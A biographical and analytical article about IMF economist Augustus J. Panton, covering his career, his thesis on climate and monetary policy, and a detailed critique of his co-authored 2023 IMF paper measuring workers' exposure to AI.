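# Augustus J. Panton: IMF economist working on AI and labor markets

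## Education and career, from Liberia to the IMF

Augustus J. Panton is a Liberian economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He trained in monetary policy and the economics of climate change, but outside those fields he is probably best known for two studies of artificial intelligence and jobs, both written with colleagues. The first is an October 2023 IMF working paper on how exposed workers in different countries are to AI. The second is "Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work", a note the IMF published in January 2024.

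Within months, President Biden's economic advisers cited the note in their 2024 *Economic Report of the President*, according to *White House Cites Research of Liberian IMF-based Economist Augustus Panton*, an article on the Liberian news site Verity News. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, also wrote to thank Panton. The article treats the research as Panton's alone and credits it with influencing American policy. This gives him too much credit, since the 487-page report drew on many economists, including several at SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University (SIEPR, 2024).

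### What the IMF does, and whose views its papers carry

The IMF lends to member governments that run short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they carry out reforms, and monitors all its members' economies, which it calls surveillance. It does both in Liberia. In February 2025 the Fund's Executive Board, which represents the member countries, considered a review of a loan to Liberia and the government's request for a waiver for missing one of the loan's conditions. In November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026), the Fund's latest country report listed corruption and a poorly funded anti-corruption agency among the main obstacles to the country's progress.

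Two of the Fund's departments matter for Panton's career. The Research Department studies questions that involve many countries and produces the *World Economic Outlook*, the Fund's regular survey and forecast of the world economy. The European Department covers the Fund's European members, with small teams of economists that each follow one country and other staff who write about the region as a whole.

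Official IMF business goes through the Board. The papers for the Liberian loan, the IMF's *First Review Under the Extended Credit Facility Arrangement* (2025), show the usual process: a staff team held talks with Liberian officials and wrote a report for the Board to consider, and the Board's chair then issued a statement. Panton's AI studies, a working paper and a staff discussion note, are less official. IMF staff publish working papers under their own names to invite comment on research in progress. A staff discussion note is aimed more directly at policymakers, but it too gives its authors' views, not the IMF's. A headline that credits "the IMF" with a finding about AI and jobs from either study overstates the finding's official standing, since the named authors are responsible for it.

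### Degrees and first jobs

The IMF's staff profile *Augustus Panton* gives the fullest account of his education and includes a complete CV. He earned a bachelor's degree in accounting and economics from the University of Liberia, graduating summa cum laude and as the university's valedictorian. He then earned two master's degrees, one in finance from Osmania University in India, with first-class distinction, and one in international economics and finance from the University of Queensland in Australia. His doctorate in economics is from the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra.

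The thesis itself is evidence of Panton's doctorate. His University of Liberia degree has some outside support, since Verity News also names him as an alumnus and adds that he went to St. Mary Catholic High School. The evidence for his two master's degrees is weaker. They appear in the IMF's CV and in an older biography on Riseupp, a site that lists online courses, but the biography describes him in his first IMF post and reads like a reworked version of what the Fund then had on file, so it adds little independent support. There is no particular reason to doubt either degree, and a staff CV at an institution like the IMF is a respectable source, but economists normally supply their own CVs.

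The evidence that Panton held a Fulbright scholarship is much weaker. The claim comes from Martin Kollie, a Liberian activist whom Verity News quoted praising Panton after the White House citation. The awards section of Panton's IMF CV does not list a Fulbright, though it includes a dean's commendation and a college tutoring prize. Fulbright is an American government exchange program whose grants to foreign students generally pay for study in the United States, and all of Panton's degrees come from Liberia, India and Australia. He may have held a shorter Fulbright award, but on present evidence the claim is better left out of his biography.

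Before his doctorate, Panton held four posts at three Liberian state institutions. His IMF CV gives no years for them but seems to list them in reverse chronological order. If so, he started in the banking department of the Central Bank of Liberia, as an officer handling investments and foreign-exchange reserves, the foreign currency and other foreign assets that a central bank holds to pay for imports and steady its own currency. He then headed the finance ministry's unit for customs risk management and trade facilitation, which means choosing which shipments to inspect and getting the rest across the border faster. He next worked as a senior economist at the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, then returned to the central bank as an economist in its research, policy and planning department.

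Some of Panton's job titles differ slightly between sources. CEPAR, the Australian research center on population aging where he was a doctoral candidate, listed him in its news item *Augustus Panton awarded Adam Smith Fellowship at George Mason University* as an "Economist" at the commerce ministry, rather than a "Senior Economist". It also listed him as head of a trade facilitation "Division" at the finance ministry, which the IMF calls a "Unit". The sources also differ on his consulting work. According to the IMF biography, he advised several private-sector institutions. CEPAR instead mentioned international organizations and named the World Bank and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, neither of which is a private company. Of these two, only Brookings has its own entry in the IMF's CV, as a research consultancy.

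Few dates are available for this period. The earliest year in Panton's CV is 2016, when Queensland's business faculty gave him its dean's commendation for academic excellence. By 2018 he was teaching in Canberra. He must have begun his doctorate around then, but there is no record of how his jobs in Monrovia fitted around his two master's degrees.

### The doctorate and the classroom

Panton completed his thesis, *Essays on Climatic Disruptions and Monetary Policy*, at ANU's Crawford School of Public Policy in September 2020. It deals with what climate change means for central banks. ANU's library cataloged it in January 2021, so it is also cited as Panton (2021).

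The acknowledgements are the best source on how a central bank economist from Monrovia came to do this work in Canberra. Panton thanks the Central Bank of Liberia for "full sponsorship" of the doctorate, and in particular Mills Jones, a former governor, and the senior managers of that time. His supervisor was Warwick McKibbin, a macroeconomist who builds models of the world economy and has long worked on climate policy. Panton writes that he arrived at their first meeting with only "disjointed research questions" and left with a direction. McKibbin also helped him make professional contacts. During the doctorate, Panton presented work or met researchers at the Reserve Bank of Australia, the US Federal Reserve, the World Bank, Brookings and the IMF, where he gave a seminar in February 2019, about two years before he joined the staff.

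McKibbin had founded the Centre for Applied Macroeconomic Analysis (CAMA), a research center at the Crawford School, and was its director in 2020. CAMA's *Annual Report 2020* (2024) describes a worldwide network of economists in universities, central banks and international organizations. They are organized into research programs, including one on climate change and energy that McKibbin co-directed. The center published 111 working papers in 2020. Panton was a research assistant there as a student and kept the connection after his degree, with the IMF's CV listing him as a research associate from 2021 onward.

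Panton taught alongside his research, and his teaching is the best-documented part of his early career because it won him university awards. ANU's College of Business and Economics gave him its tutoring award in 2018, as CEPAR reported, and in 2019 he received the Vice-Chancellor's Award for Excellence in Education. His IMF CV gives only the award's title, but ANU's official awards booklet, *Recognising Excellence 2019* (2019), lists him in the category for tutoring or demonstrating, meaning the small classes that accompany lectures. At least three other tutors, in literature, philosophy and history, won in the same category that year. In 2020, his college commended him for outstanding teaching.

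Panton also describes his classes in the booklet. He built them around current policy disputes so that students would have to apply theory to real cases instead of memorizing solutions, and he wanted them to see the limits of macroeconomic models as well as the models themselves. His one ground rule was that "there is no such thing as a silly question or answer". He ran short quizzes, used a web tool called Socrative, and surveyed students every three weeks on whether they were meeting the targets they had set themselves.

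Panton's exact rank at ANU is a little unclear. His IMF CV lists him as an associate lecturer, the most junior academic grade in Australia, from 2018 to 2020. But in August 2019 the ANU Africa Network's *Augustus Panton receives VC's Award for Excellence in Tutoring* (2019) described him as a doctoral candidate and teaching assistant, and CEPAR used the same title. The two accounts can be reconciled, since another nominee in the 2019 booklet was an associate lecturer and a doctoral candidate at the same time, and Panton's CV has a separate, undated entry for a graduate teaching and research job. Most likely he was promoted during those years and the CV uses the higher title for the whole period.

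The Adam Smith Fellowship, which he held in the academic year 2019/20, needs a similar correction. It was a program for students, but a reader could easily take it for a year on the faculty, because the IMF biography describes him as "an Adam Smith Fellow at George Mason University" right after mentioning his lecturing in Australia, and the CV lists the fellowship under teaching as well as honors. According to the Mercatus Center, the research center at George Mason that runs it, fellows come from doctoral programs at any university and meet for three weekends during the academic year and one week in the summer. They read and discuss three traditions of political economy: the Austrian school, known for its account of how markets use knowledge that no single planner has; the Virginia school, which analyzes politicians and officials as people with interests of their own; and the Bloomington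 school, which studies how communities govern shared resources. Admission was competitive, according to CEPAR, and it is fair to list the fellowship as an honor.

### At the IMF since 2021

According to his CV, Panton joined the IMF in 2021 as an economist in the Research Department's Multilateral Surveillance Division. The division looks at many economies together, and he covered the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He also contributed to the *World Economic Outlook*. In 2022 he moved within the department to the Structural and Climate Policies Division, a post closer to his thesis, and stayed there until 2023. Class Central lists Panton and Irene Yackovlev as the instructors of *Macroeconomics of Climate Change*, an IMF online course on climate science, economics and policy.

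He then transferred to the European Department in 2023 or 2024. His biographies again don't give the date, but the last Research Department entry on his CV ends in 2023, and from 2024 the CV lists work on Hungary and regional studies of Europe. He also worked on Romania in 2023, which might mean that he had already moved, though economists from other departments do join country teams. Both of the well-known AI studies came out around the time of the transfer, in October 2023 and January 2024.

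His position has been stable since then. The IMF's *Augustus Panton* profile of May 25, 2026 and its *Augustus J Panton* profile of a year earlier use the same wording, listing him in the European Department's Regional Economic Outlook Division and on the Hungary country team. For Hungary he covers monetary policy, the financial sector, structural reform and climate policy. VoxDev's *Augustus J. Panton*, an author's note on a site where economists explain research on developing countries, calls the division the "Regional Studies Division", which may be an earlier name or just a loose one.

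AI does not appear in any of these job titles or among the four fields of expertise in his CV, which are monetary policy, open-economy macroeconomics, international finance, and energy and environmental economics. But the biography at the top of the same profile lists artificial intelligence and the labor market first among his research subjects.

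## Research on monetary policy, climate and structural reform, and the route to AI

Panton's thesis consists of four papers on how a central bank should set interest rates when climate change, and the policies meant to slow it, keep changing how much the economy can produce. He wrote two of them alone. In a declaration at the front of the thesis, he estimates his share at 70 percent for a paper on Australian monetary policy, written with McKibbin, and 65 percent for one on combining climate and monetary policy, written with McKibbin, Adele Morris of Brookings and Peter Wilcoxen of Syracuse University.

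### The output gap

Many central banks practice flexible inflation targeting, which means they aim for a set rate of inflation but also try to keep output and employment steady. To do this they need an estimate of the output gap, the percentage difference between actual output and potential output, which is the most the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. A negative gap means that firms have spare capacity, so the bank can usually cut interest rates safely, while a positive gap is a warning of inflation. Nobody can observe potential output, so economists have to estimate it, and they often revise their estimates a year or more later.

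A central bank that overestimates potential output can cut interest rates too far. Suppose inflation is on target, output is 98, and the bank believes potential output is 100, a gap of −2 percent. If the bank cuts its rate by half a percentage point for each point of negative gap, it cuts by a full point. But if drought and heat have lowered potential output to 98.5, the true gap is only about −0.5 percent, and the right cut was about a quarter of a point. The rest of the cut stimulates an economy with little room to produce more, and much of the effect is higher prices.

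Even a central bank that measures the gap correctly has trouble with some shocks. When demand changes, output and prices move in the same direction, so one change in interest rates helps with both. But when a supply shock, such as a storm that closes refineries, cuts output and raises prices, higher interest rates deepen the slump and lower ones add to inflation. Panton gives the example of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, after which the US Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter of a point because it expected the harm to growth to be temporary. The Fed had already been raising rates by the same amount at every meeting since mid-2004, so the example doesn't clearly show how it responds to a supply shock.

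### Alternatives to inflation targeting in Australia

McKibbin and Panton wrote their paper on Australia for a 2018 conference at the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia, which had targeted inflation of 2 to 3 percent for 25 years. Much of the paper surveys other possible targets. They favored nominal income, the total money value of what the economy produces, which grows at roughly the rate of real growth plus inflation.

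A nominal income target is appealing because the central bank doesn't need to know the output gap. In Panton's example, potential output grows by 3 percent a year and the bank wants 3 percent inflation, so it announces a 6 percent target for nominal income growth. If extreme weather cuts potential growth to 2.5 percent and the bank still hits 6 percent, inflation is 3.5 percent. This is slightly more than the bank wanted, but it has met its target without making the slump worse, even if it never noticed that potential growth had fallen.

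McKibbin and Panton also ran their own tests on Australian inflation expectations. If people fully trust an inflation target, one quarter's inflation should barely change what they expect in later years. It did change expectations, though under inflation targeting the effect of a surprise faded after about four quarters. An extra percentage point of inflation was associated with a rise in the inflation that union officials expected two years ahead of 0.36 points before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.24 points after it.

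Nominal income is only a practical target if the central bank can forecast it, so McKibbin and Panton also compared ten years of Australian Treasury forecasts for nominal income and inflation. The typical error in the May forecasts was 1.45 percentage points for nominal income and 1.04 for inflation. In the December forecasts, it was 0.82 and 0.92. They saw little difference overall, but that conclusion favors nominal income, since its May error was about 40 percent larger.

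They thought inflation targeting had worked well, mostly because Australia's shocks had come from demand. They argued for change because they expected more supply shocks in the future, and they named three likely sources: climate change and climate policy, the growth of large emerging economies, and artificial intelligence.

This seems to be the first discussion of AI in Panton's published work, and it is about productivity, not jobs. If AI made the economy grow faster than the central bank expected, inflation would stay below target, and the bank would keep cutting rates without reaching it. Growth of 4 percent and inflation of 2 percent would, however, meet a nominal income target of 6 percent. McKibbin and Panton also cited economists who expected productivity growth to stay weak for years. They argued that uncertainty about future productivity growth would make potential output harder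 to estimate.

### Adding climate to the output gap

In the first of his two solo papers, Panton asked whether weather data could improve estimates of Australia's output gap. He used quarterly figures from 1998 to 2017 and a statistical model that splits output into a slow-moving trend (potential output) and a temporary cycle (the gap). To help explain the cycle, the model uses inflation, a survey of firms' capacity use, and changes in temperature and rainfall measured against their 1961–1990 averages. Rainfall had no detectable effect. In Panton's preferred version of the model, the effect of temperature was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest of the usual thresholds.

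He then compared each method's initial estimate of the gap with its later estimate, made with more data. A central bank can rely more on the initial estimate when the revision is smaller and the two estimates are more closely correlated.

| Estimate of Australia's output gap | Typical revision (percentage points) | Correlation of first and final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Panton's model with temperature | 0.30 | 0.98 |
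| IMF | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Hodrick-Prescott filter, a common smoothing method | 1.01 | 0.39 |
| OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The estimates from Panton's model were revised much less than those of the IMF and OECD, but it is hard to attribute this to the temperature data. The comparison leaves out the same model without temperature, so the stability could come from the capacity survey or the model's design. It was also uneven, because the IMF and OECD figures were the ones published at the time, from data that statisticians later revised, while Panton's model produced both its estimates from a single set of output data. Small revisions also show only that an estimate is stable, not that it is accurate.

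In this model, weather affects only the temporary, cyclical part of output. In his other solo paper, *Climate Hysteresis and Monetary Policy* (2020), Panton allows it to damage potential output as well. Economists call lasting harm from a temporary shock hysteresis. Heat, for example, makes workers less productive, so firms need less equipment. Because changing investment plans is expensive, firms cut back gradually, and potential output keeps falling after the heat has passed.

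For this paper, he estimated potential output, the output gap and the lowest unemployment rate that keeps inflation stable in Australia and the United States. His model used data on output, inflation, unemployment and capacity use, plus a drought index that compares rainfall with the amount of water that heat can draw from the land. He ran the model with and without the drought index and compared the results with official estimates.

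With climate included, potential output was more volatile and the output gap was generally smaller. A recession may therefore lower inflation less than a central bank expects, because some of the capacity the bank counts as idle no longer exists. Because the gap is smaller, a boom may also raise inflation less.

The paper is better at showing what climate hysteresis would mean for a central bank than at showing that it exists. The model assumes lasting damage. Panton let the effects run for up to four years because output took about that long to recover in an earlier simulation of his. His table of estimates omits how strongly the drought index moves the output gap. The nearest thing to an independent test is a comparison of inflation forecasts. Including climate improved the Australian forecasts for part of the 1990s, but in the United States a simple forecast from past inflation was more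 accurate than the climate version between 1995 and 1998. Panton calls the exercise "largely illustrative" because he had so little data. In the 2020 version he suggests that the problem will be worse in developing countries, which is plausible, though he studied only two rich ones.

### A carbon tax under three monetary rules

The paper on combining climate and monetary policy began as a discussion without new modeling. In *Climate change and monetary policy*, McKibbin, Morris and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the choice of climate policy affects how hard a central bank's job is. A carbon tax raises prices when it starts, but everyone knows the rate in advance. Tradable permits fix the quantity of emissions and leave the price to the market, so energy costs can fluctuate and make inflation harder to forecast. From earlier modeling by three of the four economists, they reported that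 a tax of $15 a ton would add about 0.8 percentage points to US inflation in its first year.

The *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* published a longer version in 2020. It kept the main title, *Climate change and monetary policy*, and added a section on the kind of economic model that policymakers would need. McKibbin, Morris and colleagues chose G-Cubed, a model of the world economy that McKibbin and Wilcoxen had built years earlier. It divides the world into ten countries and regions with 20 industries in each, eight of which generate electricity in different ways. The 65 percent share that Panton claims covers the paper but not the model, and he is listed last of the four authors on the journal version.

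According to Panton's thesis, they tested a US carbon tax of $25 a ton that rises by 5 percent a year, with the revenue going back to households. They compared three kinds of central bank over ten years. A bank that targeted only inflation caused the deepest fall in output and cut emissions the most, but only by shrinking the economy. Flexible inflation targeting did better. Targeting the growth of nominal income did better still, with less lost output than flexible targeting and about the same emissions.

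The thesis's main policy finding is modest. In the charts, output never falls more than about 0.7 percent below its level without the tax, and the three banks' results converge by the end of the decade. Nominal income targeting also brought a sharper rise in inflation at the start. Part of its advantage may come from the simulation's settings, because the bank targeting nominal income reacted ten times as strongly to a miss in nominal income as the flexible bank did to a miss in inflation. The simulation covers one tax in one country and includes no droughts or storms, so the claim that nominal income targeting suits a world of frequent climate shocks still depends on theory. The four economists wrote that "vastly more research" was needed.

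### Climate and reform work at the IMF

Soon after joining the IMF, Panton returned to the cost of climate policy as one of eight named authors of a chapter on decarbonization in the October 2022 *World Economic Outlook*. Benjamin Carton and Jean-Marc Natal led the chapter. In it, Benatiya Andaloussi, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked what it would cost in the short run to cut global emissions by 25 percent by 2030. They used a new IMF model of the energy transition and assumed that governments would use all the revenue from emissions taxes for tax cuts, subsidies or payments to poor households, and would not borrow more.

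They estimated that global growth would be lower by 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points a year and inflation higher by 0.1 to 0.4 points, depending mostly on how quickly power companies can replace fossil fuels. If governments started late and had to hurry, the upward pressure on inflation would be about three times as strong, and preventing it would cost roughly 1 percent of GDP over four years.

Benatiya Andaloussi and colleagues concluded in the chapter that gradual, credible climate policies "do not present a significant challenge" for central banks, whereas Panton had argued in his thesis two years earlier that central banks should rethink their targets. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the chapter covers only climate policy phased in over eight years and leaves out damage from climate change itself, which was half of Panton's case. Still, if the chapter is right,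 a carbon tax alone is a weak reason to give up inflation targeting.

His other IMF research from these years deals with energy and structural reform, meaning changes to the laws and institutions that shape how an economy works. In 2023 he and six co-authors wrote an IMF staff discussion note on which reforms could speed up growth in emerging and developing economies while helping them move to clean energy. He wrote a 2024 working paper with Jaden Kim and Gregor Schwerhoff on the connection between the move to clean energy and the security of energy supplies, and the journal *Energy Policy* published a version in 2025. Also in 2025, he and eight other economists wrote a working paper on reform priorities for individual European countries, a subject close to his current post. Because the author teams are so large and did not declare who contributed what, it is impossible to tell which ideas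 or results are his.

### How Panton reached the AI work

Panton does not seem to have explained publicly how he came to work on AI, but dates and author lists suggest that it was through colleagues in the Research Department.

Panton's contact with the department goes back to February 2019, when he gave a special seminar for the division that produces the *World Economic Outlook*. He thanks Malhar Nabar of the IMF for inviting him. The seminar may have helped him get hired, but it was about climate and monetary policy, so it does little to explain his work on AI.

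The author lists are better evidence. Florence Jaumotte co-wrote the 2022 decarbonization chapter, and both she and Marina Tavares worked with Panton on the 2023 reform note. Later that year Tavares and Panton wrote the IMF working paper on AI and jobs with three others, and all three of Jaumotte, Tavares and Panton co-wrote the January 2024 note. Tavares and Panton probably also worked in the same division. VoxDev's *Marina M. Tavares*, a short author's note, lists her in the Research Department's "Climate Change Structural Reforms Division", which looks like a loose name for the Structural and Climate Policies Division, where Panton worked in 2022 and 2023.

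It seems less likely that Panton brought the subject with him, although he had written about AI in 2018. Those pages were about productivity and central banks, and his thesis used figures for whole economies, while the 2023 AI paper compares the jobs of individual workers. Tavares is a closer match, because VoxDev's note on her lists labor markets, inequality, gender and AI among her interests. But the note also mentions an article on AI and jobs, so it must have been written after the research and can't show that the idea was hers. Carlo Pizzinelli, whose name comes first on the working paper, may have started the project and recruited them both.

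## The 2023 working paper: measuring which jobs AI may help or replace

*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023) has five authors, listed in the order Carlo Pizzinelli, Augustus Panton, Marina Tavares, Mauro Cazzaniga and Longji Li. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, so a different order often means that the people listed first did more of the work. That may be true here, but the paper includes no explanation of the order, and it lists Pizzinelli and Tavares as the corresponding authors. As with Panton's other IMF papers, his share of the work can't be separated from the team's.

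The team wanted to fix a weakness in existing measures of AI exposure. Most of them show where AI overlaps with a job but not whether it would help or replace the worker. Lawyers and telemarketers, for example, are about equally exposed, yet few people expect AI to affect both jobs in the same way.

### The exposure index

The team started from the AIOE, which Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. The index links ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities listed in O*NET, the American database of occupations. Felten and his co-authors crowdsourced ratings of how closely each use relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure to AI, A. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted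 by how common (L) and how important (I) each ability is in that job:

AIOE = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

The index ranks occupations against each other but doesn't measure how much of any job AI can do. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that it can't provide a headline count of exposed workers. They still report the share of workers in "high-exposure" occupations, meaning those above the median. Half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed by definition, however capable AI is, and a country's share depends only on which jobs its people do. The same is true of the widely quoted figure of 40 percent of jobs worldwide, from the 2024 note.

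### The complementarity score

The team built θ to separate jobs AI may help from jobs it may replace. They combined 11 of O*NET's 57 "work contexts", which describe the conditions people work in, with the level of education and training each job requires, and sorted the 12 measures into six groups.

| Group | What it measures | Why it might protect workers |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking | AI can't fully match a lawyer persuading a jury |
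| Responsibility | Responsibility for others' results and for their health and safety | People want a human to be accountable |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, closeness to other people | AI would need advanced and costly machinery |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions | Societies hesitate to leave grave decisions to software |
| Routine | Degree of automation (reversed), lack of structure | Unstructured work is hard to turn into rules |
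| Skills | Education and training required | Long training leaves room to teach people to use AI |

Each work context has a score from 0 to 100. O*NET sorts jobs into five training levels, which the team multiplied by 20 to put them on a similar scale. They averaged the scores within each group, averaged the six group scores, and divided by 100 to get θ. For example, an occupation with group scores of 80, 60, 40, 70, 60 and 80 would have a θ of 0.65. Actual values range from 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, to 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

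Lawyers score high on θ and telemarketers very low, since software can easily describe a product or record a customer's details. In *Gen-AI*, a set of slides on the later IMF note, Jaumotte (2024) explains θ with the similar pair of judges and clerical workers, and calls judges "shielded" by laws and social norms. "Shielded" is a better word than "complementarity" because θ mostly measures obstacles to replacing a worker. Apart from the training level, little in θ relates to whether AI would make that worker more productive.

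### A worked example

The team then used θ to reduce the exposure score:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − w(θ − θmin))

Here θmin is the lowest θ of any occupation, 0.31, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the shielding counts. The main results use w = 1. At w = 0 the formula reduces to the original AIOE.

Suppose an occupation has the median θ and an exposure of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its θ is 0.27 above the minimum, so at full weight it keeps 73 percent of its exposure, or 0.58.

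| θ of the occupation | C-AIOE at w = 1 | C-AIOE at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (lowest) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.58 (median) | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 0.78 (highest) | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The adjustment leaves even the best-shielded occupation with more than half its exposure, but it is large enough to change the ranking. At full weight, an unshielded job with an exposure of 0.50 is at greater risk than the best-shielded job in the table.

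The formula also needs a scale without negative numbers. The published AIOE scores run from −2.67 for dancers to 1.58 for genetic counselors, according to *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a World Bank study by Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025). The formula would move a well-shielded job with a negative score closer to zero, making it look more exposed. The IMF paper's charts avoid this by using a scale from 0 to 1, but the size of the adjustment then depends partly on where the scale starts.

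### How much depends on the choice of ingredients

Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the work contexts using their own judgment, and they ran several checks on the result. The six groups seem to measure different things. Communication and skills tend to rise together (a correlation of 0.60), while physical conditions and skills tend to move in opposite directions (−0.35). In a principal component analysis, which summarizes the six groups with a few combined factors, the best two factors captured only about 65 percent of the variation.

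They also recalculated θ six times, leaving out one group each time. With all six groups, θ has a weak positive correlation with exposure (0.17), so the more exposed jobs are slightly better shielded on average. Without the physical conditions group, the correlation rises to 0.41. Without the skills group, it falls to −0.21, so the more exposed jobs would be less shielded on average. The authors conclude that θ is "not excessively sensitive" to the skills group. Most broad occupational groups do keep roughly the same rank without it, but professionals drop sharply, and they matter most for the paper's conclusions about rich countries and educated workers.

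These checks show that θ's six components measure more than one factor, but they can't establish whether θ predicts which workers AI will replace, because there was little experience to test it against in 2023.

The adjustment also changes which kind of work looks most at risk. In the tenth of occupations with the highest AIOE, 86 percent of employment is in non-routine cognitive jobs and 14 percent in routine ones. In the top tenth by C-AIOE, 69 percent is in routine jobs, mainly clerical. By the original index, AI seems to differ from earlier automation in threatening highly educated workers, but by the adjusted one, office clerks are at the greatest risk, much as in earlier studies of computers.

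### Results for six countries

The team applied both measures to labor force and household surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. The surveys date from 2018–19 to 2022, and the team avoided 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. The sample covers all workers aged 16 to 64, including informal and self-employed workers. For most countries the team could match workers to more than 400 occupations, but the Indian survey used broader categories.

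British workers were the most exposed by the original index. About 40 percent of them were in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with almost 30 percent of Americans and less than 15 percent of workers in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. Exposure differed mainly because the countries had different mixes of jobs. Professionals made up nearly 30 percent of workers in the UK but less than 10 percent in India and South Africa, and over 30 percent of Indian workers were in agriculture, where exposure is low.

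The paper gives two sets of figures for workers in high-exposure jobs, and they can't both be shares of all workers. The first puts 32 percent of British workers and 29.7 percent of Americans in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, the group most at risk. The second, in a passage about jobs that are also highly exposed, puts 51.9 percent of British workers and 49.8 percent of Americans in "highly complementary occupations". Added together, they would place about 84 percent of British and 80 percent of American workers in high-exposure jobs. But the paper gives the American share as 68 percent for women and 51 percent for men, so the overall share must lie between those two figures.

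The larger figures are most likely shares of high-exposure workers only. If so, about 34.5 percent of all British workers and 29.5 percent of all American workers are in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity. This fits *Gen-AI*, a later note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) that used surveys from the same six countries. They put almost 70 percent of British and 60 percent of American employment in high-exposure occupations, split about equally between high and low complementarity.

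| Share of all workers (percent) | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Total high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | about 34.5 (inferred) | 32 | about 66.5 (inferred) |
| US | about 29.5 (inferred) | 29.7 | about 59 (inferred) |
| Brazil, Colombia, South Africa | about 20 | about 20 | nearly 40 |
| India | 14 | 12 | 26 |

The two rich countries therefore have more workers whom AI might help and more whom it might replace, which Pizzinelli and colleagues call a more "polarized" impact.

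With θ at full weight, the gap between the two rich countries and the emerging markets other than India almost disappears, because the professionals and managers who made the rich countries look so exposed are also well shielded. India stays lower because its many farm workers have little exposure to begin with. An alternative formula, in which each increase in θ matters a little less than the one before, gives much the same result. But with θ at half weight, substantial gaps remain. The similarity between countries after adjustment therefore depends on how much weight shielding should get, which is unknown.

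### Women, graduates and high earners

In five of the six countries, women were more likely than men to work in high-exposure occupations. In the United States, 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men held such jobs, and in Brazil, 52 percent of women and 32 percent of men did. More women work in offices, shops and other services, and more men do manual work. India was the exception because so many Indian women work in agriculture, and only 24 percent of women there held high-exposure jobs, compared with 28 percent of men. Exposure could both help and hurt women, since they hold more of the well-shielded professional jobs and, in most of these countries, more of the poorly shielded clerical ones. The team returned to this subject in a 2025 paper.

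In most of the countries, about 90 percent of college graduates were in high-exposure occupations, compared with less than 20 percent of workers who hadn't finished high school. The risk of replacement was spread more evenly across education levels than the possible gains. In the UK, 36 percent of graduates and 26 percent of the least educated workers were in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, while over 50 percent of graduates and 17 percent of the least educated were in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity.

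The pattern by pay was similar. Poorly shielded jobs were spread fairly evenly across earnings levels, while well-shielded jobs were concentrated among high earners, especially in the emerging markets. If θ is accurate, AI could therefore widen the gap between high and low earners even if it threatens both equally.

However, the education result is partly built in, because one of the six groups in θ is the education and training a job requires, which gives graduates' jobs an advantage from the start. The assumption that people with long training will find it easier to learn to use AI is reasonable but untested in the paper. Pizzinelli and colleagues also stress that θ describes occupations, not individuals, so a lawyer who can't work with AI may lose out even if lawyers as a whole do well.

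### The same job in different countries

O*NET describes American jobs, so the paper assumes that an accountant in India does much the same work as one in the United States. The authors argue that different equipment rarely changes an occupation's essential activities, and that when it does, statisticians usually classify the job differently. For example, a worker in a factory with few machines counts as a laborer rather than a machine operator.

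Later research suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. The March 2025 version of a study from the Institute for Structural Research (IBS) in Warsaw, *Workers' exposure to AI across development*, attributed about 47 percent of the variation in exposure between countries to differences in tasks within occupations. The October revision, *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park 2025), puts this at 78 percent and attributes 31 percent to the mix of occupations, with an overlap of −9 percent. The exact number may be unreliable, since it changed so much in seven months, but tasks account for a large part of the variation in both versions.

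Lewandowski and colleagues rebuilt the AIOE from 18 survey questions about what people do at work, such as how often they use spreadsheets or read manuals. Their version closely matched the original for American occupations, with a correlation of 0.91. They then applied it to workers' answers in 53 countries. Average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average by the original index, and 0.8 below when measured using each country's own tasks.

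Their criticism applies less strongly to the 2023 paper than these numbers suggest. They mostly compared broad occupational groups, and some apparent differences in tasks within a broad group are really differences between jobs. The IMF team used far more detailed groups for every country except India. In the World Bank study, which covers 25 countries, nearly half of American agricultural workers are classed as production managers, while about half of those in low-income countries are subsistence farmers or crop laborers. Detailed job codes capture this difference, and average exposure in agriculture is 41 out of 100 in the United States and 27 in the low-income countries.

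Even detailed codes don't remove the problem. Demombynes and colleagues found average exposure of 62 in the United States, 49 in upper-middle-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries and 37 in low-income ones, and they still regard their figures for poorer countries as an upper bound. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, reach a similar conclusion using a different exposure index and skills surveys from 46 countries. Workers in developing countries do much less of the analytical work that generative AI is best at, even in occupations classified as highly exposed. The actual difference in exposure between the IMF paper's two rich countries and its four emerging markets is therefore probably larger than reported.

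θ also comes from American data, so it may misstate how well jobs are shielded in other countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues note that where trained doctors are scarce, people may welcome medical advice from AI. Doctors there would have less protection than θ implies, which could raise the risk of replacement in poorer countries even if exposure is lower.

### Whether the shielding lasts

Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more, it may replace workers even in jobs with great responsibility and long training. The weight w on θ partly represents this possibility. A gradual fall in w from 1 toward 0 would mean that technical limits and public reluctance were disappearing. It could also rise, for instance after a public backlash against AI.

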